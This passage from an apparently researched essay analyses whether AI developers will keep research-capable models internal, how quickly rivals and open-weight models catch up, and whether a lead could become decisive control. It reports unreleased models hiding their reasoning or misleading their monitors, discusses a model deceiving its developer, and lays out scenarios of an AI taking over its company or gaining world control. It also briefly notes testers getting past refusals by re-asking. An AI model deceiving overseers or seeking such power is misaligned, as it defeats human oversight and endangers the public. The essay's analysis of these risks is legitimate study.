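Recruitment is another reason to release a system, since good researchers want to work on things other people will see. But OpenAI and Anthropic could impress recruits with proofs of the Navier–Stokes result and the Riemann hypothesis without releasing the models that found them. Companies may also need fewer recruits as AI does more of the work. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior technical jobs already make up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, and that managers now value judgement and independence more.

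A company researcher told Field and colleagues that developers also have a reason to release their models, because they can gain more by selling them to experts than by trying to automate everything themselves. AI developers know far less than other companies about every field except AI. A drug company, for example, has laboratories, patient data and decades of experience with failed drugs, which an AI company would need years to match.

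Governments could press developers either to release a system or to withhold it. The same researcher thought that if a company tried to keep a research-capable model to itself, "the US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them". Others expected milder measures, such as reporting rules and compulsory access for government agencies. But an agency could get access without the public getting any. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from every user. A government that saw advanced AI as a weapon might well want the best models kept secret, as long as it could use them itself.

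### How speed changes the incentives

| Consideration | Favours | Effect of a faster transition |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the model for AI research | Neither by itself | Raises the cost of anything that slows research |
| Shortage of chips | Withholding | Stronger, because new chips arrive too late |
| Rivals using the model | Withholding | Stronger, because they gain more in the same time |
| Rivals distilling the model | Withholding | Possibly weaker, because copies go out of date sooner |
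| Misuse | Withholding | Stronger, because society has less time to build defences |
| Public anger over jobs | Withholding | Possibly weaker, because layoffs take time |
| Need for revenue | Release | Weaker |
| Competitors' products | Release | Weaker if the leader pulls ahead |
| Recruitment | Release | Weaker as AI replaces researchers |
| Customers' expertise | Release | Weaker, because using it takes time |
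| Government pressure | Either | Unclear |

Most of these effects make withholding more attractive in a faster transition. In the software-only singularity that Erdil describes, AI progresses about 20 times as fast as now. If release work delayed a company's research by a month, the company would lose more than a year and a half of progress at today's rate. Income from customers would be of little use until the takeoff was over.

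Distillation is an exception because a rival needs time to collect a model's outputs and train on them. If this took three months, the copy would be slightly out of date at today's pace of progress, but several generations behind in an intelligence explosion. The rival could still use the original model for its own research from the day of release, so the developer would have more reason to block that use than to worry about copies.

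Anger over jobs might also matter less in a very fast transition. Davidson thought businesses would need about ten years to adopt AI for most cognitive tasks, so a six-month takeoff could end before most workers had felt its effects. In a gradual transition, job losses would have time to become a political issue, and companies might hold back models for that reason even though most other considerations would favour selling them.

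A company doesn't know how fast the transition will be, so its decision depends on what its leaders expect. If they expect an intelligence explosion within a year, they have reason to withhold a new system, even if they turn out to be wrong. If they expect ordinary progress, they will probably keep selling.

### What researchers expected in 2025

The best evidence of what people in the field expect comes from interviews that Field and colleagues held in August and September 2025. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven by searching published work for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement", eight among participants in relevant conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and other interviewees' recommendations. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics,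 three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

The interviewers asked what organisations would do with AI that could significantly speed up AI research. Twenty people gave a clear answer. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, three of whom said it would depend on the company. The researchers also counted how many transcripts contained each reason:

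| Reason | Favours | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a competitive advantage | Withholding | 12 |
| Limited computing power | Withholding | 10 |
| Security and preventing the spread of capabilities | Withholding | 6 |
| Need for revenue and investment | Release | 10 |
| Intervention by governments or regulators | Release | 7 |
| Business model and company culture | Release | 6 |
| Value of outside customers' expertise | Release | 4 |
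| Secrets would get out anyway | Release | 3 |

One person could mention reasons on both sides, so these counts don't show how many people expected public release. Only four people clearly expected it, so at least six of the ten who mentioned the need for money as a reason to release did not clearly expect companies to do so.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, reporting that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The two figures most likely measure different things. The ten expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, whereas the 17 probably include people who expected the best systems to become more closed while the public still got weaker ones. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), the study's lead author describes the mixed group as expecting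 some hybrid, such as selling a distilled model and keeping the strongest one.

The ten and the six people with mixed answers total only 16, so the 17 must include at least one of the five who gave no clear answer or the four who expected public release. The study doesn't explain the count of 17, so ten is the safer figure to quote for the claim that companies would withhold these models outright.

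Field and colleagues also found a divide between companies and universities over whether AI would automate research, though not over what companies would do with it. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path from existing methods, while academics more often thought major obstacles remained. Everyone who worked at a leading company took the subject seriously and said colleagues discussed it regularly. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers thought about it, and another said academics who raised it risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

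The interviewees' explanations were that people inside the companies had repeatedly seen AI exceed expectations, that people who believed in rapid progress were more likely to join, and that companies had investors to impress. A professor from China said Chinese AI companies focus on applications and making money. If that's right, they have less reason to withhold their models than American companies whose leaders expect an intelligence explosion.

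The study is too small to show what AI researchers in general think. Only about one in seven of those invited agreed to take part, and people who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to accept, though those running the study tried to include sceptics. Even a random sample of 20 would have a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way on a result of 50%.

One researcher devised the categories of reasons, without an independent check. Claude sorted the interviewees into those who expected internal use, public release or something in between. Claude's maker is one of the companies in question, which is a possible conflict of interest, though there is no sign that it affected the results. Field and colleagues say they are not claiming to have found a consensus.

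The six interviewees who gave mixed answers seem to have been the most accurate so far. Anthropic has since sold models that fit the interviews' loose definition of research-capable AI, so the people who expected companies to withhold such models outright have so far been wrong. But Anthropic blocks Fable from doing some of the work of building frontier models, and Field writes that companies and governments increasingly keep more powerful and less restricted models for themselves.

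### Forecasts of a widening gap

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues predicted that developers would use a growing number of systems only internally, "possibly for the entirety of their service period", in which case the public would never get them. They acknowledged that they had little evidence for this. They cited a few models that companies had used for months before release, but a delay doesn't show that a company intends to withhold a model for good. Their best example was Safe Superintelligence, a company whose plan implies that the public would get none of the models it built on the way to superintelligence.

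The incentive they describe has become stronger since then. In 2025, companies used AI mainly to write code, but by late 2026 METR thought AI was responsible for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Field describes a possible "incentive flip", a point at which keeping a model for research becomes worth more than selling it. Nobody outside the companies can say exactly where that point is, because it depends on the value of research that hasn't happened yet.

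Patel, writing on 2 December 2026, forecasts that the gap between developers' internal and public systems will widen "by default". With faster progress, a delay of the same number of months means a larger difference in ability. The delay itself will probably grow too, because as AI improves, release brings more work and more public opposition, while the income from today's models looks small compared with what a company could earn by reaching superintelligence first. Patel concludes that companies will eventually no longer need to serve users.

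Patel's main evidence is the leaked letter from Situational Awareness. According to the letter, as quoted by AdamYedidia, Anthropic's own staff and systems accounted for roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. If that estimate is right, internal use has grown much faster than customers' use. But Anthropic could be using the same models that it sells, so the figure doesn't show that the company is withholding more of its models' abilities.

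The first half of Patel's forecast is nearly certain if progress speeds up and release lags stay the same. The second half is less certain, because Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing strong models throughout 2026, and Anthropic has hundreds of billions of dollars of computing to pay for. Patel's claim that users will stop being necessary is most plausible for a company that is close to superintelligence and already has enough chips. Until then, a developer that stopped selling good models would be risking its business on a forecast of its own progress.

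### The argument inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some employees of the leading companies want to withhold models for safety reasons. In November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. According to Mills's sources, the best unreleased models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

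OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company promised to release its best models or said it would keep them internal.

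In its reply, Anthropic identifies a weakness in the case for internal-only use. Withholding a model keeps it from terrorists and criminals but doesn't protect against a model that deceives its own developer. Such a model could do more damage while helping to build its successor than while answering customers' questions. Patel argues for this reason that a model too untrustworthy for the public is also too untrustworthy to do AI research. The argument is convincing for deception but less so for misuse, since a company might reasonably trust its staff with a model it wouldn't give to strangers.

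The employees and Patel also disagree about whether companies would profit more from releasing a model or keeping it internal. The employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, which here would mean releasing a dangerous model. Patel thinks companies seeking profit will keep their models internal. Both could be right at different times, because a company has reason to sell access when it needs income within a year, but reason to wait if it expects superintelligence by then.

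Mills reports a possible compromise in which the companies keep their strongest models to themselves but sell products based on them for business, science and mathematics. The developer would earn money without giving rivals direct access to the model. A customer could buy a proof or a drug design without knowing what else the model could do.

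## How fast rivals and the public catch up

If a developer keeps its best model to itself, how long everyone else goes without a comparable model depends partly on its competitors. They can rebuild its methods, train on its models' outputs, steal its weights or find the same ideas themselves. If a competitor catches up and publishes its own model's weights, the public gets access to a comparable model that same day.

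### How capabilities spread without permission

Developers used to publish their main methods. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in an open paper. The leading companies now publish much less, but competitors can still get hints from a finished product. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. And after OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several companies had their own within months, some trained with several times less computing power.

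Researchers also spread what they know by changing employers and by gossiping. This helps the leaders at least as much as the followers, because people move in both directions and the leaders pay more. Epoch estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, after adjusting for cost of living.

Distillation gives followers a bigger advantage. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several smaller models. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%, so a very small model can't learn everything R1 can do. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this kind of training, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch guesses that distillation makes up for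 much of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, but probably not all of it.

In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their strategy (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They said the companies got around regional blocks through resellers called "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They also said Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its model Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot worked fast, since Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights at the end of July.

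Some of the advisory's details are wrong, however. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in late September. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports Moonshot's claim that K3's gains came from its own design work. It adds that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, improved again after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. That is some evidence for Moonshot's account, but K3.1 Pro builds on K3, and outsiders don't know how well the defences worked.

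A rival that stole a model's weights and had enough chips to run it could start using the model immediately, without training it or understanding how the developer made it.

Rivals can make the same discovery without any contact with the leader, though it helps to know that it is possible. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners broke after the first one did. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem began with a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems.

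### What secrecy and speed would cut off

| Route | Under tighter secrecy | In a transition lasting months |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Stops | Mostly too slow, because rivals still have to rebuild the method and train a model |
| Staff changing jobs | Slows, because fewer people know the whole method | Mostly too slow |
| Distillation | Stops if the developer withholds the model | Works, but copies soon go out of date |
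| Theft of weights | Gets harder | Works at once for a thief with enough chips |
| Independent discovery | Continues, with fewer hints | Works only for rivals already close behind |

A developer could cut off distillation by not selling its best model, and Epoch expects this would make it hard for companies with less computing power to keep up. A fast transition affects theft less than the other ways rivals catch up, so a developer in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have more to fear from spies than from competitors' research.

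Training time also limits how quickly rivals can respond. Epoch points out that even a company that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release might need three months to train its own. In an intelligence explosion, the leader could get years further ahead in those three months, measured at today's pace.

Rivals that know the method still need chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Those two companies still spent much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that even with copying, they had to find out for themselves what works. Epoch expects companies with more chips to run more copies of the best AI on their own research, which could widen the gap even if each company's share of chips stayed the same.

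### Whether leaks keep everyone level

In the 2008 debate, Hanson argued that leaks prevent any one firm from getting far ahead. He thought the gains from each great transition of the past had spread more evenly than the last because know-how travelled more easily. Other apes could not copy what early humans learned, and humans took over most of the planet. Foragers could copy farming to some extent, and Britain's neighbours copied its industry within decades. He also thought that most progress comes from many small innovations, so a firm that cut itself off to protect its own would lose access to the much larger number made elsewhere. He therefore expected AI projects that shared their work to beat one that worked alone.

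Yudkowsky answered that a self-improving AI need not trade or share. Firms depend on one another because none can make everything it needs, but an AI that redesigns itself would get most of its improvements from its own work. He also doubted that AI systems with different designs could make much use of one another's parts. If each improvement made the next one faster, a small lead could become a huge one before much had leaked to rivals.

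The history of language models supports Hanson's view on sharing. Nearly all developers use the same basic design, and distillation transfers skills through ordinary text, even between models with different designs. The leading companies have also stayed close in performance. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, released about seven weeks earlier. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place.

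But companies have been selling their models throughout this period. Much of the leakage Hanson describes comes from trade, and a developer that stopped selling its best models would lose income but close off the easiest way to copy them. Yudkowsky's answer is therefore strongest for a developer that already has the chips and money it needs. Anthropic is not yet in that position, because it still depends on customers and investors to pay for its computing. Even a self-sufficient developer could not stop others from having the same ideas, as GCHQ found with public-key cryptography, so to stay ahead it would have to improve faster than its rivals could rediscover what it knew.

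### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models give the best evidence of how quickly the public catches up, because anyone can download and test them. Estimates of their lag in 2026 range from about three to ten months.

The lowest estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. The best open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro. The first publicly available closed model to reach its score, Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

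Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It used its own index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark results and recalculated the index from each. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

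In a comparison of 17 benchmarks, also from 2026, open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot look up. The comparison divides each benchmark into levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching a level and the first open model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several levels in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached them 4.3 months later, in January 2025.

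Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well on cybersecurity in October as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had put the lag at four to seven months, based on GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it.

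### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they define catching up differently. Epoch's 5% rule is lenient, since an open model can pass while still scoring below the closed model. If Epoch had required a higher score, its average lag would have been six months. The 17-benchmark comparison is stricter. A new open model may reach several levels at once, including some that closed models reached long before, and each of those gaps can count. This gives a longer lag than counting only the gap to the most recent closed model that the open model matches.

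The measured gap also depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model had not changed. Raschka's figure describes a single day soon after a strong release, whereas Epoch's covers five months, including long waits between releases. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that customers could already use the model on Moonshot's servers on 23 October, before anyone could download it and 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out.

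The choice of tests probably matters most. Companies can train their models on tasks that closely resemble those in public benchmarks, and open-weight models tend to do worse when the questions are private, so public benchmarks may exaggerate how close these models are to the leading ones. Private tests may be biased in the other direction. To keep their questions secret, people who run these tests often use outside hosting companies instead of the Chinese developers' own servers, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. That could explain some of the gap on private tests, though hardly a difference of four months.

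All of these estimates measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from how long the followers will take to reach the leaders' present level. The second question matters more for planning, but answering it requires forecasting chips, talent and the effect of AI on research.

Studies also disagree about whether open models are catching up faster. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. It finds that the time roughly halved from one era to the next. Open models took 8.5 months to catch up in the era of reasoning models and 4.8 months in the current era of agents, when Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch, by contrast, found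 that the average lag had grown slightly, from three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. The 17-benchmark comparison also found that the gap had been widening since January 2025.

These findings are compatible. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long followers take to reach a fixed target, but the leaders keep releasing new models in the meantime. Anthropic and OpenAI together released a model every 51 days on average in the current era, so they would have released about three more while Kimi was catching up with Opus 4.5. The halving also depends on only three eras, whose boundaries the analysts chose. The estimates from Epoch and the 17 benchmarks are better guides to how far behind the public is at any given time.

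A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. AISI reported in July that open-weight models were closer behind closed models in cybersecurity than they had been in 2025. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, still judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models. Both assessments can be right, because only a few months earlier two closed models had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen.

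### The distance to the internal frontier

These lags start at a closed model's release, because outsiders can't test it earlier. The developer has the model before then, so the gap between open-weight models and the best internal systems also includes the release lag, which the table assumes is two months.

| Measure | Behind released models | Behind internal models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months | 5 months |
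| General index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months | 6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, public tests | 4–6 months | 6–8 months |
| 17 benchmarks, private tests | 8–10 months | 10–12 months |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 months | 6–9 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | 8–9 months |

If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a developer with a five-month lead over the public has models that can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as the public's can, and a twelve-month lead raises that to ten times.

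The two-month release lag is only an assumption, and the real lag could easily be longer. The capability released in Fable 5 took 15 weeks to reach the public. Adding that lag to Raschka's 93 days gives about six and a half months. If a developer never releases a model, the public has to wait until someone else builds an equally good one.

Many people can pay for a closed model instead of waiting for an open-weight one. As long as developers keep selling their best models, these customers are behind the internal frontier only by the time it takes to release a model. If developers stopped selling them, open-weight models might become the best available to the public, and they would probably improve more slowly without closed models to distil.

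### Access without adoption

People can have access to a model for years without using it much. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, although anyone could download it from January 2025. That is surely an exaggeration, but later models have been used much more. By August 2026, Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day.

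The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to spread through the economy. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products, each of which has its own limits. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to rearrange the machines and the work around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

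Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Makers of self-driving cars likewise needed years of experience on real roads, which they could gather only slowly because errors can kill people. On this view, high benchmark scores are weak evidence of how soon AI will change most work. A test by Epoch supports this view. In October 2026, it tried six models on 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate its staff's jobs.

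The usual reply is that AI research doesn't depend on adoption by the rest of the economy. A developer needs only its own staff to use the model, and they know more about it than anyone else. They don't have to wait for a regulator's approval or a customer's budget, and a failed experiment wastes computing time rather than endangering lives. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code. Anthropic could automate its research while hospitals and courts still use AI much as they do now.

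Anthropic has a milder form of the problem Narayanan and Kapoor describe, since its employees can't keep up with their agents. But a single company of enthusiasts is far easier to reorganise than a health service.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore supports a forecast of when AI will change ordinary work much better than a forecast of when a developer will have superhuman AI. Even the first forecast would fail if superhuman AI could overcome the obstacles itself, for example by designing products that companies can use without reorganising, or by running new companies that replace the old ones.

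### When catching up is the danger

In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, an essay for AI Impacts, Bergal considers the danger that a very large number of people could build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. In a related scenario, somebody builds safe AGI first, but it can't protect the world from the unsafe systems that others build soon afterwards. People who worry about one developer getting too far ahead, by contrast, find fast followers reassuring.

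Bergal observes that large organisations make most of the advances in AI, and that smaller teams soon reproduce them with far fewer resources. Large organisations are also bad at keeping software secret from determined, well-funded opponents, and they have a reason to stay open because secrecy makes it harder to recruit. If individuals could get much more computing power and unsafe AGI were much easier to build than safe AGI, the world could suddenly become very vulnerable.

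The condition about computing power looks doubtful now. Training a leading model has become so expensive that even established companies would find it hard to overcome a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, so individuals are unlikely to train AGI from scratch. But they don't have to if somebody else trains it and publishes the weights, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the best models from no more than a year earlier.

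Safeguards would offer little protection, since users can train them away and often don't need to. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. These models are also cheap. AISI estimated that one run of its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude models it used.

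None of these models is AGI. AISI describes the lag as a preparation period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally good model without safeguards. Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to do this.

Slow adoption makes this harder, because a fix protects only the people who install it. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Defenders have to update millions of computers, because an attacker with a copy of the model needs only one unprotected target.

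A gradual transition could make Bergal's scenario more likely, because followers would have time to reach each dangerous level of ability before the leader had built defenses against it. In a fast transition, the leader might get past those levels before anyone else reached them. Bergal suggests investing in information security and secrecy. Kokotajlo's case for openness mostly concerns different information, so a company could guard its weights and training methods closely and still tell the public what its models can do.

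## When a lead becomes control

A developer ahead of its rivals can outsell them, but it usually can't stop them from catching up. It could if it had what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough to let it dominate the world.

Someone with this advantage could be too cautious or too decent to use it. If they did use it, the result might be what Bostrom calls a singleton, which KatjaGrace summarizes as a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a tyranny or an AI.

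### Why one project might finish alone

In past technology races, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. Bostrom argued that if AI goes from human level to superintelligence (the "takeoff") in less time than that, the leader will finish its takeoff before any other project starts one, and can then stop the others. He thought it very unlikely that two projects would go through a fast takeoff at the same time, but expected several to go through a slow one together. He thought a moderate takeoff could involve either one project or several.

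Projects whose takeoffs overlap may still end up very unequal. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months ahead. Each project needs nine months to reach the crossover, after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before the second project reaches the crossover.

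| Month | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts takeoff | Six months from starting |
| 6 | Three months from the crossover | Starts takeoff |
| 9 | Reaches the crossover | Six months from the crossover |
| 12 | Has strong superintelligence | Three months from the crossover |
| 18 | Has had superintelligence for six months | Has strong superintelligence |

The takeoff lasts twice as long as the lead, yet the leader is the only project with superintelligence for six months. But KatjaGrace points out that before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the project during those nine months.

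The leading developers of late 2026 are closer together than Bostrom's two projects, at least in the models they sell. But even a gap of seven weeks would matter if progress accelerated enough. In the simple model of automated research with r = 2 and a first doubling of six months, a rival might follow the same path seven weeks behind the leader. The leader's software would be about 1.2 times as good as the rival's after the first seven weeks, and about 12 times as good by the end of the tenth doubling. The rival would still be seven weeks behind, but the leader would now improve far more in that time. This assumes that the rival has as many chips as the leader but learns nothing from it.

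### Whether ability becomes power

A superintelligent system on a company's servers would start with no army and few factories, and it would need electricity that a government could cut off. Bostrom's conclusion therefore also depends on the premise that a large enough lead in ability can make up for these disadvantages.

In a guest contribution to a discussion led by KatjaGrace, Christiano doubted that a lead would become control. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners gain more by selling or leasing them than by using them alone. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, its output would be only about $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's.

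Budgets have grown since Christiano wrote this in 2014. A developer that spends $100 billion a year would need a hundredfold increase to reach the same output, which is still an enormous jump but far more plausible than a 10,000-fold one.

Another participant objected to using output as the test, because a project wouldn't need half of the world economy if it could defeat the strongest armies or steal what other people produced. Christiano replied that AI looks better suited to production than to war, which takes large investments in people and equipment. He thought a government was much more likely to seize a rich AI company's assets than the company was to get away with robbing the world. He made an exception only for very fast change.

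The participants also argued about the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Sceptics answered that the Spaniards brought diseases to which the local people had no immunity, and that many local rebels joined them. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have local allies too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge afterwards. If so, the AI would not need its own army, but it would need people willing to act on its advice, and other people could try to stop them.

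The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage. The mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell advocated launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the US government instead proposed handing its bombs to an international agency under the Baruch plan, which Stalin rejected. A participant in the discussion doubted that the United States could have won outright, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. A country can therefore hold a unique weapon for four years without gaining control of its main rival, partly because it chooses not to try and partly because one weapon may not be enough.

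Bostrom expects an AI to show less restraint than governments do. Governments seldom risk everything they have for a small chance of gaining much more, but an AI might have goals that make such a gamble worthwhile.

*Situational Awareness*, an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, grants that a country can fall behind on stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles without upsetting the military balance, but argues that whichever country leads on superintelligence will have a decisive advantage. This is easier to believe of a country than of a company, because a country already has an army, factories and the legal right to use them. However, rival countries might hack the leader's project or even bomb its data centres before it finishes, provided they knew in time that a takeoff had begun.

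### How a gradual takeoff could do it

In a 2019 essay on decisive advantage in a gradual takeoff, Kokotajlo accepts Christiano's forecast of something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He asks how long a lead would have to be to be worth having in such a period.

Kokotajlo argues that a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world during the Industrial Revolution and the century after it. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all the others. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints.

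If change is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. Kokotajlo thought leads of that length were fairly common in technology. He also expected leaks to speed up much less than research, because spies and employees would still be human and because secrets are easier to keep within one company than within a national economy. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. A company also would not have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors or a parent company might support it for about five years. He thought there was a more than 30% chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive advantage in such a takeoff.

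Kokotajlo answered the objection that everyone else could join forces against the leader by saying that AI research is harder to pool than trade, because it depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would amount to another project, which might then have the decisive advantage.

Kokotajlo later withdrew the main argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 100 useful ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 100 new ones a year. The leader is a year ahead. If the rival speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put the leader only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas that the rival lacks.

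Whether the leader can keep its lead in time depends on where its ideas come from. If every project keeps all its discoveries to itself, the lead stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is always three seconds behind. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research speeds up its rivals too, and the lead in time shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead during a tenfold speed-up would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years at the old pace.

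One reader asked whether the number of ideas in a lead might matter more than its length in time, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might. By that measure, a lead that shrinks from a year to five weeks but contains the same number of ideas has the same military value, and a one-year lead was never enough to conquer the world.

Automated research could revive much of the original argument. If AI did most of the leading companies' research, most of their new ideas would come from inside the company and stay there. The leader would then stay the same number of months ahead instead of losing ground. If progress were ten times as fast as it is now, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. If it were a hundred times as fast, the same lead would equal 25 years, close to Kokotajlo's 30. But the lead would hold only if the leader kept its secrets throughout and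 its rivals were no better at automating their own research.

Kokotajlo still thinks a single company with about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but did not think a company could. They may have been talking about different things, because Kokotajlo was imagining a company that took over the US government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, all greatly improved by AI, rather than through war. He usually assumed that the company's own AI had taken over the company first.

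### What the speed of takeoff settles

In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model in which the length of takeoff doesn't affect whether one AI wins. They imagine two AIs that both seek power. Each takes off in time T, and the other AI starts a lag of L after the leader. Once the leader has finished its takeoff, it needs time A to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival. The rival, once it has finished its own takeoff, needs time D to set up a defence. The leader wins if

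T + A < L + T + D

Because T is on both sides, it cancels out, which leaves

A < L + D

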